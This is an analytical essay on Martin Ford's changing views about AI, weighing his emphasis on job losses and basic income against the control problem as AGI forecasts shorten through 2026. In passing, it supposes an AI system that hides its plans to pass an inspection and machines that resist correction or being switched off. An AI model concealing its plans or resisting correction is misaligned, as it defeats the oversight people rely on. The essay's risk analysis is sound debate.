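Ford's conclusion can hold without the claim about distraction. People can reasonably spend more time on harms that already affect them than on one that may arrive in 2070, whether or not the two compete for attention. The conclusion can also hold despite some doubt about how many specialists are at work, because a shortage discovered in 2022 would leave decades to train more.

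Ford's argument would fail if the timeline were much shorter. If superintelligence were ten years away rather than 50, loss of control would itself be a near-term danger, and on Price's principle a grave one. Specialists would have little time to find a solution, and governments might have to act before one was found. Ford's wording shows that his argument depends on the timeline, since he complained about attention to things that "aren't going to be a concern for decades". Someone who accepted everything else he told Mason, but expected AGI by 2030, would have to reject his advice to the public.

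### Regulating uses and leaving research free

Ford's policy for AI relies on the same timeline. He wanted governments to set up a specialist agency for AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration. He told The Irish Times that specialists at such an agency, not Congress, should make the rules, as specialists do for financial markets. One Goodreads reviewer reports that the agency proposed in the book would have enough expertise of its own to work with industry and universities. Ideally there would be global standards too, but Ford expected individual countries to regulate first. The United States, Russia and China had all refused to support a United Nations ban on autonomous weapons, each for fear that the others would cheat.

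The agency would regulate particular applications of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Ford told Mason that he did not favour "regulating or limiting research into artificial intelligence". He wanted more investment in it, because he thought people would need AI to deal with climate change, the next pandemic and global poverty. His main example was AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem scientists had worked on for 50 years.

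This arrangement suits near-term harms such as bias in hiring, which appears when an employer uses the software, but it suits the control problem badly. In Bostrom's examples, the danger lies in the system's goal, which its developers set before anyone applies to use the system. A system that hid its plans could also pass an inspection. The agencies Ford takes as models have broader powers than he proposes. The Food and Drug Administration also decides when a company may test a new drug on people, so an AI agency that copied it closely would have some power over development.

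Some proposals would slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to build other kinds of AI instead. Aguirre would restrict what developers may build, whereas Ford in 2021 would have restricted only what people may do with it. Much of this disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Aguirre thought that by 2025 AI was beginning to match and exceed people across many cognitive domains. Ford believed AGI was 50 or 100 years away, and if so, limits on research would delay new medicines and clean energy to prevent a danger that nobody can yet create.

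Competition with China gave Ford another reason to oppose limits. AI has military uses, and he said that the West "can't afford to fall behind". He also feared that China would export its surveillance technology and, with it, a worldview at odds with Western values. Yet investing more and trying to stay ahead of China would make it harder for a leading developer to pause and check its system, as Bostrom had recommended to Ford. It could also make superintelligence arrive sooner, and Ford's ranking of the risks depends on its being decades away.

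## What Ford has said since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after Ford told the FUTURES Podcast that a machine far smarter than people was at least decades away. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In *Rule of the Robots*, Ford had argued that progress from making networks bigger was starting to run out, and that bigger networks were very unlikely to develop real concepts of the world. ChatGPT and its successors tested this reasoning, on which Ford's order of priorities depended.

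### The interviews of 2023

Bottom Line Personal, an American consumer publication, interviewed Ford soon afterwards. The interview is undated but probably from 2023, because it treats ChatGPT's high score on the bar exam as recent news and calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped early in 2024. Asked about the dangers of AI, Ford said that software can clone people's voices from audio they have posted online, that chatbots will eventually replace people whose work is repetitive or formulaic, and that institutions are letting AI make decisions about people's lives and health. As an example of the last danger, he said that plans in Medicare Advantage, a form of health insurance for older Americans, increasingly use AI to decide whether to pay for care, and that refusals have reached new highs.

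Ford did not mention extinction or loss of control, but that proves little about his views. The interview gives practical information to consumers, who can distrust a familiar voice on the phone or appeal an insurer's refusal, but can do nothing in particular about superintelligence. Ford gave Roland Berger a similar list of practical concerns in 2018, when he was also asking leading researchers whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

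Ford gave three causes for AI's sudden improvement: much faster computers, neural networks, and the vast amounts of data that people produce now that nearly everything they do is digital. Faster computers and more data are the main ingredients of scaling, which he had thought in 2021 was running out. He also said it was "hard to predict what new skills the algorithms will learn", although two years earlier he had been fairly confident about what they would not learn from scale alone. He did not say that the programs understood anything, only that they were so fast that they "almost appear to have human thought".

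In May 2023, Ford talked to the BBC about a Goldman Sachs report that automation could eliminate 300 million jobs across the European Union and the United States, which he thought could be dire (reprinted in China Daily, 2023). *These are the jobs that AI can't replace* (World Economic Forum, 2023) quotes him telling the BBC that white-collar employees were more threatened than Uber drivers, because AI could write reports but "we still don't have self-driving cars". *AI and the Jobless Future* (Mosley, 2026) notes that by November 2026 driverless taxis were starting to operate in many cities. Ford's comparison was reasonable when he made it, but the reason he gave was out of date within about three years. His belief that superintelligence was decades away also relied on what AI could not yet do.

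### The 2026 edition of *Rise of the Robots*

Ford "extensively updated" *Rise of the Robots* to cover generative AI, robotics and their consequences for jobs and the economy, and Basic Books published the new edition on June 2, 2026. The publisher's description has the same emphasis, and the catastrophe it refers to is economic ("catastrophic levels of inequality and economic insecurity"). Mosley considers the title a sufficient summary of the book. But the 2015 edition had the same title and devoted a chapter to superintelligence, so neither description rules out a serious discussion of the subject in the 416-page new edition.

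Ford mentions superintelligence in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from the new edition. The magazine *In These Times*, which calls its journalism "worker-first", published the excerpt. Ford starts with people who expect AI to eliminate jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within a few years. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, want to automate all human work as fast as possible, and point out that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year.

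Ford then turns to the race between the big technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025, and that June Mark Zuckerberg offered some of OpenAI's top employees up to $100 million to join Meta. Ford writes that Zuckerberg's desperation was perhaps justified, because many top experts think the industry might achieve AGI "within roughly the next five years". He adds that many in the field are already looking beyond AGI to "the near-term arrival of artificial superintelligence".

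Ford then turns to money rather than to whether anyone could control such a machine. The companies cannot lose money indefinitely (OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024), so they will need a return on their investment, and one obvious way to get it is to sell software that replaces salaried workers. In this argument, the prospect of superintelligence helps explain the spending, which is a reason to expect job losses.

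In the excerpt, Ford names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as competitors whose systems researchers and investors constantly compare and rank, and he calls the competition "often brutal". He discusses only what this means for work and the economy. A similar situation had worried him in 2018, when he and Bostrom discussed how rivalry could keep a leading developer from pausing to check its system.

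### Whose forecast it is

In the excerpt, Ford reports that many experts expect AGI by about 2031 and that others are "far more skeptical". If the sceptics are right, he writes, progress may level off, and AGI may require breakthroughs in entirely new areas of research. He does not side with either group or give a date of his own.

Even so, his position has shifted. In 2021 Ford argued that fundamental innovations would have to come before AGI. In 2026 he attributes that argument to "critics", introduces it with "if", and presents it alongside the opposing view that steady improvements to today's LLMs will lead to AGI in less than a decade.

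The expert opinion that Ford reports has moved much further. In 2018 he summed up his interviewees' view as AGI in 50 years at the earliest. The comparison is loose, since the "many" experts he mentions in 2026 need not be a majority and may not be the people he interviewed. But Ford based his long timeline partly on what researchers told him. If their views justified a long timeline in 2021, the views he reports in 2026 are a reason to take a short one seriously.

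Ford's main argument does not depend on either camp being right. He writes that virtually all jobs are specialised, so AI that can do most of someone's work tasks can replace that person even if it is useless at everything else. He cites a Microsoft diagnostic system that the company says is up to four times more accurate than doctors on particularly challenging cases. Similar tools are emerging in law, finance, customer service and programming. He expects these technologies to displace so much labour that a "new social contract" becomes inevitable.

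Ford's point that AI can take jobs without AGI is a better argument for worrying about jobs than the one he gave in 2022, because it holds whether AGI is five years away or fifty. But it is weaker support for putting jobs ahead of superintelligence, which he advised the public in 2022 to leave to specialists because it was so far off. The newer argument shows that job losses may come soon, but it doesn't show that AGI will come late.

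### Interviews in the summer of 2026

The interviews Ford gave when the new edition came out were also largely about work. Andrew Yang, who had campaigned for president on a basic income, spoke to him for half an hour in *The Robots Are Coming for Your Job* (2026), an episode of the Andrew Yang Podcast released on June 1. They discussed why $725 billion of spending on AI infrastructure "almost has to come back through labor cuts", as the episode's description puts it. The next day the Breaking Math podcast released a conversation with Ford. Its five listed key topics included employment, basic income and the shift from physical robots to software agents, but not superintelligence.

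On June 23, 2026, the Polish newspaper *Puls Biznesu* carried an interview that Ford gave to the Danish newspaper *Børsen*. Its Polish title, *Początek końca kapitalizmu?* ("The beginning of the end of capitalism?"), comes from Ford's words. A company that replaces its workers with AI cuts its costs and raises its profits, but when whole industries do this, the people who used to buy their products no longer have the wages to buy them. Ford thinks that a significant part of society will inevitably be unable to find traditional work, and that leaving these people to fend for themselves will fail socially and economically.

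He had made this argument as early as *The Lights in the Tunnel*, which describes a trap where each company gains by automating, whatever the others do, but all of them lose when all of them automate. An AI developer that wants to slow down and check its system is in a similar trap, since a rival may overtake it. But the collapse that Ford describes, even if it ended capitalism, would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. People could recover by changing how they distribute income, which is the purpose of his proposed basic income. They might not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

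In August 2026, Ford gave an interview about AI, jobs and basic income. According to its published summary, he explains "why AI won't take most jobs until models learn on the job". Today's LLMs do most of their learning before anyone uses them. A model generally needs further training, or notes it can look up, to retain a correction for years as a new employee can.

This condition makes Ford's forecast about jobs more cautious, but it also brings job loss closer in time to AGI. A model that could learn almost any office job by doing it would nearly meet the definition of AGI, at least for intellectual work. If most jobs are safe until such models exist, the worst job losses and the first AGI could arrive at around the same time. Ford's advice to deal with jobs first assumed they would be decades apart. He could answer that a company only needs a model that can learn one job well, which is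 easier than learning them all. Job losses would then come somewhat earlier than AGI, though perhaps by only a few years.

The Lavin Agency, which books Ford as a speaker, still advertises a talk in which he "compares the threats and opportunities that super-intelligent machines bring us". This is weak evidence that the subject remains important to him, because the wording is the agency's and "super-intelligent" may only mean very capable. The page also lists *Architects of Intelligence* as his most recent book, so parts of the page probably date from before 2021.

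### Ford's ranking on a shorter timeline

When Ford said "decades" in February 2022, he was ruling out superintelligence before about 2042. Many forecasts from late 2026 give much earlier dates. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026) reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, thinks AI could equal the top specialists in nearly all fields by about the end of 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to do this in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

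In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave a later median date for full automation, 2040, but that is still earlier than 2042. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts may be wrong, but Ford's ranking is hard to defend if they are even plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that one intelligence explosion in a hundred would end in existential catastrophe. Erdil thinks an explosion is more likely to come later, but still gives a 20% chance of one before 2029. The chance of a catastrophe from an explosion before then would be about 1 in 500, which is 20,000 times Price's rough limit of 1 in 10 million for a danger to the whole species.

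A shorter timeline also makes job losses more urgent. Lin expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable. Ford can therefore still say that jobs deserve immediate attention, but he can no longer use timing to show that they deserve it more than loss of control does.

So far the job losses have also been milder than Ford feared. Mosley, citing *Forbes*, writes that AI has mainly reduced entry-level openings in knowledge-based professions and has not yet caused mass layoffs. In a November 2026 review of *Rule of the Robots*, the blogger Bidrohi concludes that Ford underestimated how fast AI would advance and overestimated the severity of some of its short-term economic effects. If Bidrohi is right, both mistakes count against Ford's ranking of job losses ahead of superintelligence, because superintelligence is closer than he thought and job losses are arriving more slowly.

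Some writers doubt that even very capable AI would cause the unemployment Ford predicts. Polemic Paine compares AI researchers to the labourers who dug Britain's railway cuttings in the 1830s, who knew more than anyone about moving earth but would not have foreseen package holidays or commuter suburbs. Polemic Paine therefore trusts people like Lin on what AI will be able to do and when, but not on how society will respond. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

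These objections concern Ford's fears about jobs and largely don't address the control problem. New industries might well employ the people AI displaces, as they did when farming fell from about nine in ten American workers in 1790 to under 2% today. But that history isn't as reassuring about machines that resist correction, because farm machinery never resisted being switched off.

If AGI arrives soon, Ford's remedies depend on solving the control problem. To pay a basic income, a government must be able to tax the wealth that machines produce, and people can make a new social contract only if they still have the power to do so. In 2019 Ford wrote that AGI would almost certainly lead to superintelligence soon after. If AGI arrives around 2030, governments may have only a few years to put his economic programme in place before its success depends on whether the machines still do what people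 want.
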